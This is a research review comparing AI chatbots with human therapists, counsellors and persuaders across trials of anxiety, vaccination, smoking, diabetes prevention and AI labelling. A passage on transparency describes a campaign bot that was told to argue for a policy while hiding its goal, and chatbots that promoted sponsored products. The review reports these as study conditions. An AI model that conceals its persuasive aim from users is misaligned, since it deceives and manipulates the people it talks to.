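The clearest result in favour of therapists comes from Spytska's *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2025). She randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones to psychotherapy or daily support from a chatbot called Friend. Anxiety fell by 45% on one scale and 50% on another in the therapy group, and by 30% and 35% in the chatbot group.

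The therapy was unusually intensive, at three one-hour sessions a week, so the trial doesn't show how Friend would compare with the weekly session that most clients get. The trial also had no untreated group. If anxiety would have fallen by 20% without treatment, therapy added 25 percentage points on the first scale and the chatbot 10, a much wider relative gap than in the raw figures. Spytska credits the therapists' emotional depth and adaptability, but the extra hours or the contact in person could explain the result equally well.

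It is also unclear how advanced the chatbot was. Spytska describes Friend as AI-powered, but *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* describes a Ukrainian first-aid chatbot, also called Friend, as a decision tree without AI. If they are the same program, the trial provides little evidence about language models.

The Swedish trial also favoured humans, but inconclusively. Patients with human feedback finished 1.15 points better on a 68-point scale of social anxiety than those with AI feedback, with an interval from 5.9 points in the humans' favour to 3.6 in the AI's. Given the preset margin of 3.3 points, the trial did not show that AI feedback was non-inferior. It stopped early, with 263 of a planned 480 participants across all groups. Ten of the 13 therapists were students in their final term, which makes this a poor test of skilled practitioners. Patients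 who took the course without feedback did about as well as those who received it, so feedback of either kind may have made little difference.

Therapists may have a larger advantage with patients whom chatbot trials usually leave out. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out that most studies cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and often exclude people with severe or multiple conditions. A chatbot could match therapists in those studies and still be a bad choice for someone with delusions, who may need a conversation partner that won't go along with the delusions.

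## Whether skill at changing opinions carries over to personal decisions and habits

If persuasion is a general skill, an AI that argues more persuasively about planning law should also be better at getting a drinker to cut down. The opposing view is that facts do little for someone who already knows he should change. The drinker may lack confidence, a plan or another way to get through the evening, and more facts about his liver wouldn't provide these.

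The experiments with debaters and canvassers offer some support for the opposing view. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The lead was 8.7 points among participants with relatively low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with high agreement, although people who already agree have less room to move on a 100-point scale. A drinker who wants to stop is more like the participants who knew more and already agreed, with whom the AI had a smaller advantage.

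### Changing minds and prompting action

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the link between opinions and actions directly in petition experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants spent about seven minutes talking to an AI about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A control group discussed something neutral, such as recycling. Participants rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation. To sign it, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

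In the first experiment, the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. The researchers tested 15 versions of the AI, combining five models with three types of instructions. The correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signatures was only 0.05, though it should have been high if one skill lay behind both results. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

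Giving people facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but had no such advantage for getting signatures. In the first experiment, an AI told to provide facts raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for an AI with randomly chosen instructions, but the two had almost the same effect on signing. In the second experiment, providing facts raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan exactly when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, leading them through a series of increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6, and letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

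The correlations are less conclusive than they look, because one is based on 15 versions of the AI and the other on only eight strategies. By a standard approximation, the true values could range from about −0.5 to +0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to +0.8 in the second. Chance error in the estimates also tends to pull correlations towards zero. The results for facts are stronger evidence, because the pattern was similar in both experiments. Facts were still useful, since 16 points is a large effect.

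AI can prompt actions as well as change opinions, and it beat professional canvassers at raising donations. But the method that works best on opinions may not work best on behaviour. The AI's lead over debaters seems to come largely from how many claims it makes, so there is little reason to expect the same lead in counselling.

The experiments also suggest that an AI mainly helps people act on goals they already support. It increased signatures mainly among people who already supported the petition, although it changed attitudes mainly among those who did not. Many counselling clients likewise agree with a goal but haven't acted on it. Martin's decision to sit beside a friend at Thursday's meeting is the kind of plan that worked well in the experiments. However, participants could sign the petition straight after the conversation and then forget about it, whereas Martin has to act days later,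 when he is nervous, and then again every week.

### Two vaccination trials with opposite results

Vaccination takes more effort than signing a petition but doesn't require a new habit. Two trials tested whether chatbots could persuade parents to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Some talked for at least three minutes with the language model GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. Others read government health information for at least three minutes, and the rest received nothing.

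The chatbot in its usual style raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.48 standard deviations compared with receiving nothing, and a version with short, conversational replies raised it by 0.33. The government information did at least as well, at 0.53, although it was shorter than the usual chatbot's text and didn't address each parent's concerns. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on intentions, while the government information still had a modest one. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated.

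Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, found almost the reverse. They studied 2,671 parents of girls at Chinese middle schools and gave half of the school classes two weeks' access to a vaccine chatbot, which they present as the kind of conversational AI that language models power. By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of those receiving usual care. That is about one extra family for every 19 offered the chatbot, though most of them had only made an appointment. Yet the chatbot had no detectable effect on how many parents said they were willing to vaccinate.

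The parents' starting points may explain the difference. In China, nearly three-quarters were already willing to vaccinate, and they often asked the chatbot about practical matters such as eligibility, cost and booking, as well as side effects. In the other trial, parents initially rated their likelihood of vaccinating at 27 out of 100 on average. Many of the Chinese parents may have needed help acting on a decision more than a reason to make it.

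The chatbot's persuasion may not explain all of the Chinese result. Parents typically used it once, for about three minutes, and a text message with a booking link might have had some of the same effect. The chatbot also led many more parents to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49%, against 18% with usual care), so doctors and nurses may have done some of the persuading. Neither trial compared the chatbot with a human adviser.

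### Motivational interviewing by chatbot

Smoking is a better test of whether a chatbot can change a habit when more information is unlikely to help. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to counsel smokers using motivational interviewing. Clinicians who knew the method well helped refine the instructions, for example by having the chatbot wait to make a plan until the smoker was giving fewer reasons not to quit.

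The chatbot talked once, typically for about 19 minutes, with each of 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Most had little confidence that they could quit. A week later, their average confidence had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. Their rating of how important it was to quit rose by only about 0.5, and their readiness to quit straight away did not detectably change.

We would expect this pattern if smokers lack confidence more than they lack reasons to quit. But the study had no control group, and the researchers had mostly selected people with low confidence, so some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. Also, although confidence predicts quitting, a conversation could raise it without helping anyone to stop.

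Ali and colleagues had to use other people's research to compare the chatbot with human counsellors. They cite a study in which smokers' confidence rose by 2.5 points after five sessions over ten weeks. This was a larger rise than the chatbot achieved, but those smokers had five times as many sessions and may have differed in other ways.

The chatbot followed the principles of motivational interviewing closely. Software that Ali and colleagues checked against human raters classified 98% of its remarks as consistent with the method, compared with 92% in a collection of good human demonstrations. Of the smokers' remarks for or against change, 59% were in favour, compared with 53% in the demonstrations. This comparison is also inexact, because the demonstrations covered various problems besides smoking.

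Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, compared a language model with therapists more closely, but could not measure any effect on clients. They gave the model real conversations up to the therapist's next turn and asked it to write the reply. George and Gane (2026), in *Testing AI Therapy Responses Before They Reach Patients*, report that the model's replies often suited the conversation but were wordier than the therapists' and fitted slightly less well as conversations went on. The replies also differed in meaning from the therapists' replies, which alone isn't a fault, since two good therapists would probably say different things too.

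*ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot with 23 smokers, mainly to find out whether the service was practical and acceptable. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) still described the evidence on language models in this kind of counselling as limited. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a trained counsellor and then counted how many changed their habits.

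### An AI programme against human coaches

A diabetes prevention trial did compare AI with humans in this way, but the AI was not a chatbot. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, studied 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes (blood sugar that is high but below the diabetic range). They referred half to an app called Sweetch and half to a programme in which human coaches held 16 weekly remote sessions, then less frequent ones for the rest of the year.

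Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) describe the app in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*. It tracks weight and physical activity, offers short lessons and sends reminders to the user's phone. It adjusts the reminders based on how the user behaves after each one, using reinforcement learning, a form of AI that needs no language model. The features they list do not include conversation.

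Participants succeeded if they stayed out of the diabetic range for a year and met at least one of three targets: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% while exercising for at least 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.2 percentage points. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 31.7% with the app and 31.9% with coaches, so the app passed its non-inferiority test.

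This trial tested habits over a full year, and researchers measured weight and blood sugar directly. But it doesn't show that AI can persuade people as well as a coach, because the app included little persuasion. It may show that measurements and reminders can replace much of what a coach does. App users most often chose weight tracking, activity tracking and the digital scale as the features that helped them. However, the trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either programme helped, and some people's HbA1c would have fallen by 0.2 points through ordinary variation.

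People referred to the app were also more likely to start (93.4%) than people referred to coaching (82.7%), according to the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*. If only people who started could succeed, then 58 of the 171 who started the app (34%) and 59 of the 153 who started coaching (39%) did so. Coaching might therefore be more effective for people who start it, yet produce the same overall result because fewer do. But the people who started coaching may also have been more motivated, so this calculation can't settle the matter. The overall result is more useful to a clinic choosing where to refer patients.

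The results for weight alone were less certain. With the app, 16.9% of people lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 20.0% with coaching, and the data are compatible with the app's true rate being almost 10 percentage points lower. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports that patients still valued human connection in this kind of programme, even though the app had matched the coaches on the main outcome.

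### Following advice and being better off

A chatbot can influence what people do without improving their lives. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured both in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests.

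Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice. They did so even when the advice was demanding or hard to reverse, and more than 60% followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes. In the control group, which discussed hobbies, 59.5% also reported following advice, because GPT-4o makes suggestions on that subject too.

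The 16-point gap doesn't measure how many people the AI persuaded to do something they would not otherwise have done. The two groups received different kinds of advice, and some people may already have planned to do what was suggested. People also don't follow AI advice automatically. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants were less likely to take an AI's moral advice when it came with a poor justification.

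At follow-up, there was no detectable difference in well-being between people who had discussed personal matters and the control group. Straight after the conversation, their well-being had been slightly lower than the control group's, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem. People who followed the advice did improve more than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

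Giving the AI personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and led to slightly higher well-being at follow-up. The researchers chose at random which users' details the AI received, so these differences are better evidence that tailoring helped than a non-random comparison would be. Even so, users who got tailored advice reported no higher well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies.

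The hobby chat was an active control, a more demanding test than most therapy chatbots have faced. The study therefore suggests that discussing the problem added nothing to the benefit of a pleasant conversation. But well-being may be the wrong measure for some advice. Someone who has a suspicious mole checked may benefit greatly without feeling happier three weeks later. The study also had no human advisers, and a single conversation with a counsellor might have done no more for people's well-being.

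### When a large shift could be a failure

In all of these trials, the researchers either wanted people to change in a particular direction or asked whether they felt better. Some counselling aims instead at an informed choice that fits the client's own values, as with the woman wondering whether to leave her husband. Likewise, a genetic counsellor may see someone deciding whether to be tested for an incurable disease they could have inherited. If nearly everyone who saw that counsellor chose the test, the counsellor might be pressuring them.

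In such cases, we can't tell good counselling from bad by the average shift in people's choices. Suppose that 100 people are considering a test, and 50 intend to take it while 50 intend to refuse. If they understood the test properly, 15 people in each group would change their minds. The other 70 already intend to do what they would choose if well informed.

An ideal counsellor would help all 30 of the others to change their minds. Fifteen would switch in each direction, so 50 people would still take the test and an opinion experiment would record no effect. Now suppose a persuasive chatbot talks 30 of the refusers into the test, including the 15 who would want it if they understood it. The number taking the test rises to 80, which would look like an impressive 30-point effect. But 15 people who were right to refuse have now accepted, and the 15 who were wrong to accept still do, so the number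 making the choice they would make if well informed is still 70.

To evaluate this kind of counselling, researchers would have to measure what people understood, what mattered to them and whether their choice fitted both. A chatbot could do well by explaining the options clearly and answering questions at any hour. It would have to avoid favouring one option, whereas researchers told the AI to favour one in the experiments on policy and petitions.

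Chatbots can find it hard to inform people well about ordinary medical decisions. In the largest study of people using language models for such decisions, researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners found that the models could give inaccurate and inconsistent advice when users asked about their symptoms. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that users often didn't know what information to give the model, and that slightly different wording could produce a very different answer. Users also struggled to tell good information from bad when a reply contained both. A skilled counsellor can ask for missing information. Newer models may do this more often, but researchers would have to test that with real users, because the models in this study had done well on standard tests and still faltered in conversations with people.

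## How the medium and beliefs about the partner affect the result

Almost every comparison between chatbots and people is open to two objections. The first is that therapists trained to work face to face do worse when they have to type, which biases the comparison in the chatbot's favour. The best trial of therapy by text is evidence against this. The second is that people respond differently when they know or suspect that their partner is a machine. Experiments on this have had conflicting results, partly because participants so often guess whether their partner is human.

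### Therapy in writing

To find out whether writing weakens therapy, researchers have to keep the therapist human and change only the medium. Pullmann, Rouvere and colleagues (2025) did this with 850 American adults in *Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression*. The 76 licensed therapists worked through Talkspace, an online therapy company. Half the patients could write to their therapist whenever they liked, and the therapist replied between 15 minutes and 14 hours later. The other half had a weekly video session of 30 to 45 minutes.

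| | Messages | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-9 at week 5 (14.4 at the start) | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Responded by week 5 | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| In remission by week 5 | 21.1% | 16.5% |
| Responded by week 12 | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| In remission at week 12 | 31.4% | 30.3% |
| Disengaged by week 5 | 13.2% | 21.3% |

Patients counted as responders if their score fell by at least half or their therapist rated them much improved, and as in remission if their score was below 5. Only the difference in disengagement was statistically significant. The response rates leave out people whom the researchers could not assess, most of whom had disengaged. Counting them all as non-responders gives response rates of 25% for messages and 22% for video at week 5.

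Pullmann and colleagues expected messages to do better, so they set no non-inferiority margin. Judging from their figures, scores fell about 0.45 points more with messages than with video over the first five weeks, with an interval from roughly 1.1 points more to 0.2 points less. Messages would therefore count as non-inferior even with a margin of 1 point. The results at week 12 are harder to interpret, because patients who had not improved received both messages and video from week 6.

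Video may still have led to a warmer relationship with the therapist. Among patients who responded to treatment, alliance ratings did not detectably differ between the video and message groups. Among those who did not respond, message patients rated the alliance about half a standard deviation lower than video patients did at week 4. The gap shrank to about a quarter of a standard deviation once both groups were getting some video. The researchers chose these subgroups by outcome, so the comparison is no longer fully random. Message patients' depression improved as much as video patients' did, despite the weaker alliance among those who did not respond.

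The trial left out people who said they had difficulty with messages or video, and therapists who dislike writing are unlikely to work for Talkspace. Part of the improvement would have happened without treatment, which makes any two treatments look more alike, and the trial had no untreated group to measure that part. Some of the researchers also worked for Talkspace, and the paper calls for insurers to pay for therapy by message. Still, the trial had about ten times as many participants as the earlier randomised trial, which had 83 (Song, Litvin and colleagues, 2023, *Comparing Message-Based Psychotherapy to Once-Weekly, Video-Based Psychotherapy for Moderate Depression*).

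Video is a reasonable substitute for meeting in person. *Predictors of Disengagement and Symptom Improvement Among Adults With Depression* cites meta-analyses in which phone or video therapy for depression worked about as well as face-to-face therapy. It describes the evidence on text-based therapy as mixed. In one Swedish trial, patients who had eight weeks of therapy by email were no better off after six months than people who had used a guided self-help programme or been on a waiting list.

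Human persuaders may be at a disadvantage in text chat because they have to type quickly. Elite debaters had to write each message while a stranger waited, whereas the AI they were compared with replied almost at once. They were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. A Talkspace therapist could take hours to write a reply, so typing speed would be a poor explanation if a chatbot outperformed therapists who worked that way.

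### Voice, video and attentive listening

Speech would remove much of the AI's speed advantage. Its typical reply of nearly 300 words would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few listeners would sit through six such replies. If the AI won mainly by making more claims, a spoken contest should be much closer.

Nobody seems to have compared the persuasiveness of voice chatbots and skilled humans, and there is little evidence on voice chatbots at all. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a language model that spoke its replies changed people's opinions more than a control conversation did. But only 24 people took part in the spoken version. They could also read a transcript on the screen, and each audio clip was limited to 30 seconds.

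Working face to face might also let clients see a therapist's face and let her show that she is listening. Neither seems to add much to political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive in video than in text.

Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested whether listening attentively makes persuasion more effective. Professional canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration in video conversations of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Attentive listening gave people a better impression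 of the canvasser and made them think more about the conversation, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

This is stronger evidence than the debaters' own reports of how much they listened, because the researchers assigned the listening at random and had trained people do it. It makes it less likely that canvassers and debaters lost to the AI because their warmth didn't come through in text. It is less informative about therapy, because the canvassers had their story ready before they met anyone, whereas a therapist has to listen to learn that Martin's manager asked for a copy of his slides.

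### The six-arm trial of feedback

People's beliefs about a treatment can change how well it works. In an experiment that Hlynsson and colleagues cite, people with social anxiety took the antidepressant escitalopram. Some knew what it was, while others thought it was an active placebo. The response rate among those who thought it was a placebo was less than a third of the rate among those who knew. If believing that help comes from a machine similarly weakens its effect, a chatbot could do worse than a therapist even when its words are just as good.

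Their own trial, published in October 2026, compared AI-written with human-written feedback in an online CBT course for social anxiety. It varied who wrote the feedback independently of who participants were told wrote it. Of the five groups that took the course, four received feedback, and two of those four were told truthfully who wrote it.

| Who wrote the feedback | What patients heard | Patients | Their later guess (0 = certainly AI, 100 = certainly human) |
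|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Therapist | 45 | 58 |
| Therapist | AI | 43 | 30 |
| AI | Therapist | 44 | 35 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22 |
| Nobody (self-help) | – | 44 | – |
| Nobody (waiting list) | – | 43 | – |

The patients agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. The human therapists knew that some of their patients would think an AI was writing to them, but didn't know which ones. The psychologist who checked the AI's messages never changed any, so patients read exactly what the model wrote. The review could still matter, because a harmful message might turn up only once in several thousand.

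Before treatment, 74% of applicants found the course more credible when they imagined a human giving the feedback, and 14% preferred the AI version. Yet telling patients that an AI was writing to them had no detectable effect on their anxiety at the end of treatment or on alliance. Patients told this scored 0.73 points lower (slightly better) on the 68-point anxiety scale, with an interval from 5.5 points lower to 4.1 points higher.

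The guesses in the table suggest one reason. Most patients who received AI feedback under a therapist's name still suspected an AI, and even those who had a real therapist and were told so were far from sure of it. The label moved the average guess by only 20 points out of 100. Patients had agreed that they might be deceived, which may have made them all suspicious. The trial shows that the label had little effect on these patients, but not what would happen if someone were convinced that a person was writing to them.

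The trial mainly tested whether AI feedback was no worse than human feedback, within a margin of 3.32 points (0.30 standard deviations). The therapists led by 1.15 points, with an interval from 3.62 points in the AI's favour to 5.91 points in the therapists' favour. Because the interval includes therapist leads larger than the margin, the trial did not show non-inferiority.

With the planned 480 patients and the same difference, the unfavourable end of the interval would still have been about 4.7 points. To bring it within the margin, the researchers would have needed nearly five times as much data as they had.

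Missing data add to the uncertainty, because only 48 of the 88 patients in each pair of feedback groups completed the final questionnaire. Those with human feedback averaged 24.2 and those with AI feedback 28.2, a gap of 4 points. The main analysis estimates a gap of 1.15 points because it also uses the weekly scores of patients who later stopped answering. Among only those who finished, the gap is 3.12 points after adjusting for initial scores. A Bayesian analysis found a 79% chance that the true difference is within the margin, a 17% chance that AI feedback is worse by more than the margin and a 4% chance that it is better by more than the margin.

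A more basic problem is that patients did about as well without any feedback. The treatment groups together finished 13.6 points better than the waiting list. If the course itself produced nearly all of that difference, who wrote the feedback and how it was labelled had little chance to affect the result. A label could have a larger effect where the conversation is the whole treatment.

### When the partner argues

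Outside therapy, researchers have tested labels on many more people. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote theirs, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were not told who the author was. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Messages with the AI label moved opinions 1.0 point less than those with the human label (interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more). Nearly everyone believed the AI label, so disbelief does not explain the small difference. Older people reacted more to the AI label.

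*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested AI labels in a conversation rather than a single message. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The bot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that it was an AI. The effect of the notice was within the study's preset margin for equivalence to zero. One likely reason is that 98% to 99% of participants in every group, with or without a notice, knew they had talked to a chatbot.

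A third group also saw the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to hide its goal. This cut the effect to 6.3 points. Participants seem to have cared much more about what the partner was trying to do than about what it was. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly found that chatbots persuaded people less when they seemed politically biased.

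But openness about the goal does not always weaken persuasion. In experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, telling believers in conspiracy theories that an AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it. Marking such products as sponsored and warning people beforehand lowered this only to 55.5%. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants may have reacted mainly to the order to conceal, which sounds dishonest. Openness is less of a risk for a therapy chatbot, because its users already know that it is meant to change how they feel and usually want it to succeed.

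### Two experiments that disagree

Personal beliefs may be more sensitive to labels than opinions on policy. Two experiments tested this with nearly the same method and got different results.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. Some thought they were talking to an AI, while the others had been introduced to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two groups. The researchers never said that the expert was human, but in comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly took the partner for a person and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

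*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) covers only conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants' confidence in the theories fell by about 13 points when they thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a social worker in training, and by 7 points when they knew it was an AI. They also found the supposed human more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people might mind less about losing face in front of a machine.

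Part of that gap may arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but had no reason to exclude similar people from the AI group. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade. Judging by the published statistics, about 180 people remained under the human label. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average fall under that label would have been about 9 points, not much more than 7. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, so the average fall would probably have been larger than that.

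Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake, and that chatbots have lost some of their reputation for neutrality. If the first explanation is right, therapy should be among the areas where an AI label reduces persuasion most, because it is so personal. The six-arm trial found no sign of this, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

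### When the partner sympathises

Labels have a clearer effect on how empathetic people find a reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply, but people found replies more empathetic when they were labelled as written by a human. The more people suspected that the human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it.

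*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises a study that varied both who wrote each reply and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies, but this advantage disappeared when people believed an AI had answered. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard. Labels may raise people's opinion of human replies as much as they lower their opinion of AI replies. In another study, cited by Hlynsson and colleagues, disclosing the author raised the ratings of human replies and left those of AI replies largely unchanged.

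People who feel less heard may still be helped as much. *Third-party evaluators* also mentions an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally whether they thought their partner was a person or an AI.

### What blinding can and cannot answer

In a blind comparison, participants don't know who wrote what, so any difference must come from the words and how they arrive. An open comparison also includes the effect of knowing:

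difference in open use = effect of the words + effect of the label

In the study of feeling heard, the AI's responses made people feel more heard than human responses did, but people felt less heard when a response was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so people who knew the true source felt about equally heard by either. A blind test alone would have shown only the AI's advantage.

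The two effects can also be added for the six-arm trial. In the analysis that separates them, patients did 1.11 points worse when an AI wrote the feedback and 0.73 points better when they were told that an AI wrote it. With honest labels, AI feedback would therefore be about 0.4 points worse than a therapist's. The interval around this estimate is wide, from roughly 6 points better to 7 points worse, because only the 89 patients who were told the truth provide direct evidence.

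A blind test, in which participants don't know whether a person or a chatbot is writing, is the better way to find out whether a language model can match a counsellor's skill with words. A clinic deciding what to offer its patients needs a test in which participants do know, because it can't deceive patients about this for years. In the European Union, companies that provide chatbots have had to make sure since 2 August 2026 that users know they are dealing with an AI. If knowing this makes the treatment work better or worse, the clinic needs to count that as part of the treatment's effect.

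Blinding is also hard in a live conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94% of people with an AI adviser recognised it as one, even though the AI and human advisers took about equally long to reply. People with a human adviser did no better than chance, and 53% thought they had talked to an AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants to guess whether their partner was human, because most people had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. An instant reply of 300 words probably showed many of them that they were talking to an AI. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, participants rated it 7.5 points more human. Since AI labels have had so little effect on how persuasive political arguments are, recognizing the AI is unlikely to explain why it persuaded people more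 than humans did.

In an open trial of therapy, patients who know they have a chatbot may report their symptoms differently without feeling any different, and the people most put off by the label may never enroll. Hlynsson and colleagues' advertisements mentioned AI, and the trial enrolled only people willing to accept a chance of getting it. Even among them, 49% would have preferred feedback from a human therapist and 13% from an AI.

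## Whether ratings of empathy and skill predict real change

Testing whether a treatment relieves depression takes months and many patients, so many researchers instead ask judges to read transcripts or single replies and score them for empathy or skill. They treat a high score as a sign that clients would benefit. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a review of 55 papers on language models in mental health care, found only four that measured effects on treatment, and only two of those included diagnosed patients.

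Judges usually rate whole sessions of CBT with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). They score skills such as setting an agenda, understanding the client and helping her discover things for herself. The maximum score is 66, and 40 counts as competent.

### The Limbic study

The best result for AI on this scale comes from Limbic, a London company that makes mental health chatbots. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) describes an experiment with 227 people. Each was randomly assigned to a live, unscripted session with a language model alone (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model with Limbic's clinical reasoning system added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts without knowing who or what had produced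 them.

The raters scored the AI with the added system above the therapists on every aspect of skill, including empathy and avoiding harm. It also scored 43% higher on the CTRS than the plain models, which could mean a rise from 28 points to the pass mark of 40, or from 40 to 57. About 74% of its sessions scored higher than "the top 10% of human therapy sessions", which presumably means they beat a score that only one in ten human sessions reached.

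The participants don't seem to have noticed an advantage of that size. Their ratings of the alliance did not differ significantly between the AI and the therapists.

According to the therapy provider Emora Health, all the sessions took place by text and only six therapists took part. Six people can't represent a profession very precisely. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, the scores of 29 Stockholm therapists on a revised version of the scale had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The average of six therapists picked at random from such a group would typically differ from the group's average by about 2.7 points (6.5 ÷ √6). That difference is too small to explain a very large lead, but the calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that the six therapists were poor at typing or were used to spreading their work over many sessions.

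The AI may also have been unusually well suited to the test. Limbic's system checks each draft reply and steers the session through the stages of CBT, from setting an agenda to closing, and several of those stages earn marks on the CTRS. A therapist who dropped the agenda because the client was upset might lose marks, even if that was the right decision.

Limbic has a commercial interest in the result, and its own researchers led the study, according to its press release on Business Wire. Blind scoring makes it hard for that interest to affect the scores, but it could still have affected design decisions, such as which therapists to include and whether to use a single text session.

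### Recovery among the heaviest users

Rollwage and colleagues also looked for benefits outside the experiment by analysing 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Some used it by themselves in North America, while others were having therapy with a human in England's National Health Service. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the clinical reasoning system recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure.

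Nobody assigned these users to high or low exposure. The system does most during structured exercises and least during open conversation, so exposure depends partly on what each user chooses to do, and people with the energy for exercises may be more likely to recover anyway. As an invented example, suppose the system has no effect, and 60% of motivated users recover but only 25% of the others. If motivated users make up 77% of the high-exposure group and 23% of the low-exposure group, the recovery rate will be 52% in the high-exposure group and 33% in the low-exposure group. The researchers may have adjusted for some differences between users, but only for those they had measured.

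Limbic has also run a randomised trial of its app, which McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) describe in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. For six weeks, 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression had either the app or a digital workbook with the same CBT material. App users spent an average of 61 minutes on it, nearly four times as long as the workbook group. Yet depression scores fell by 2.7 points in both groups. Anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook. Neither depression nor anxiety scores fell significantly faster in one group than in the other.

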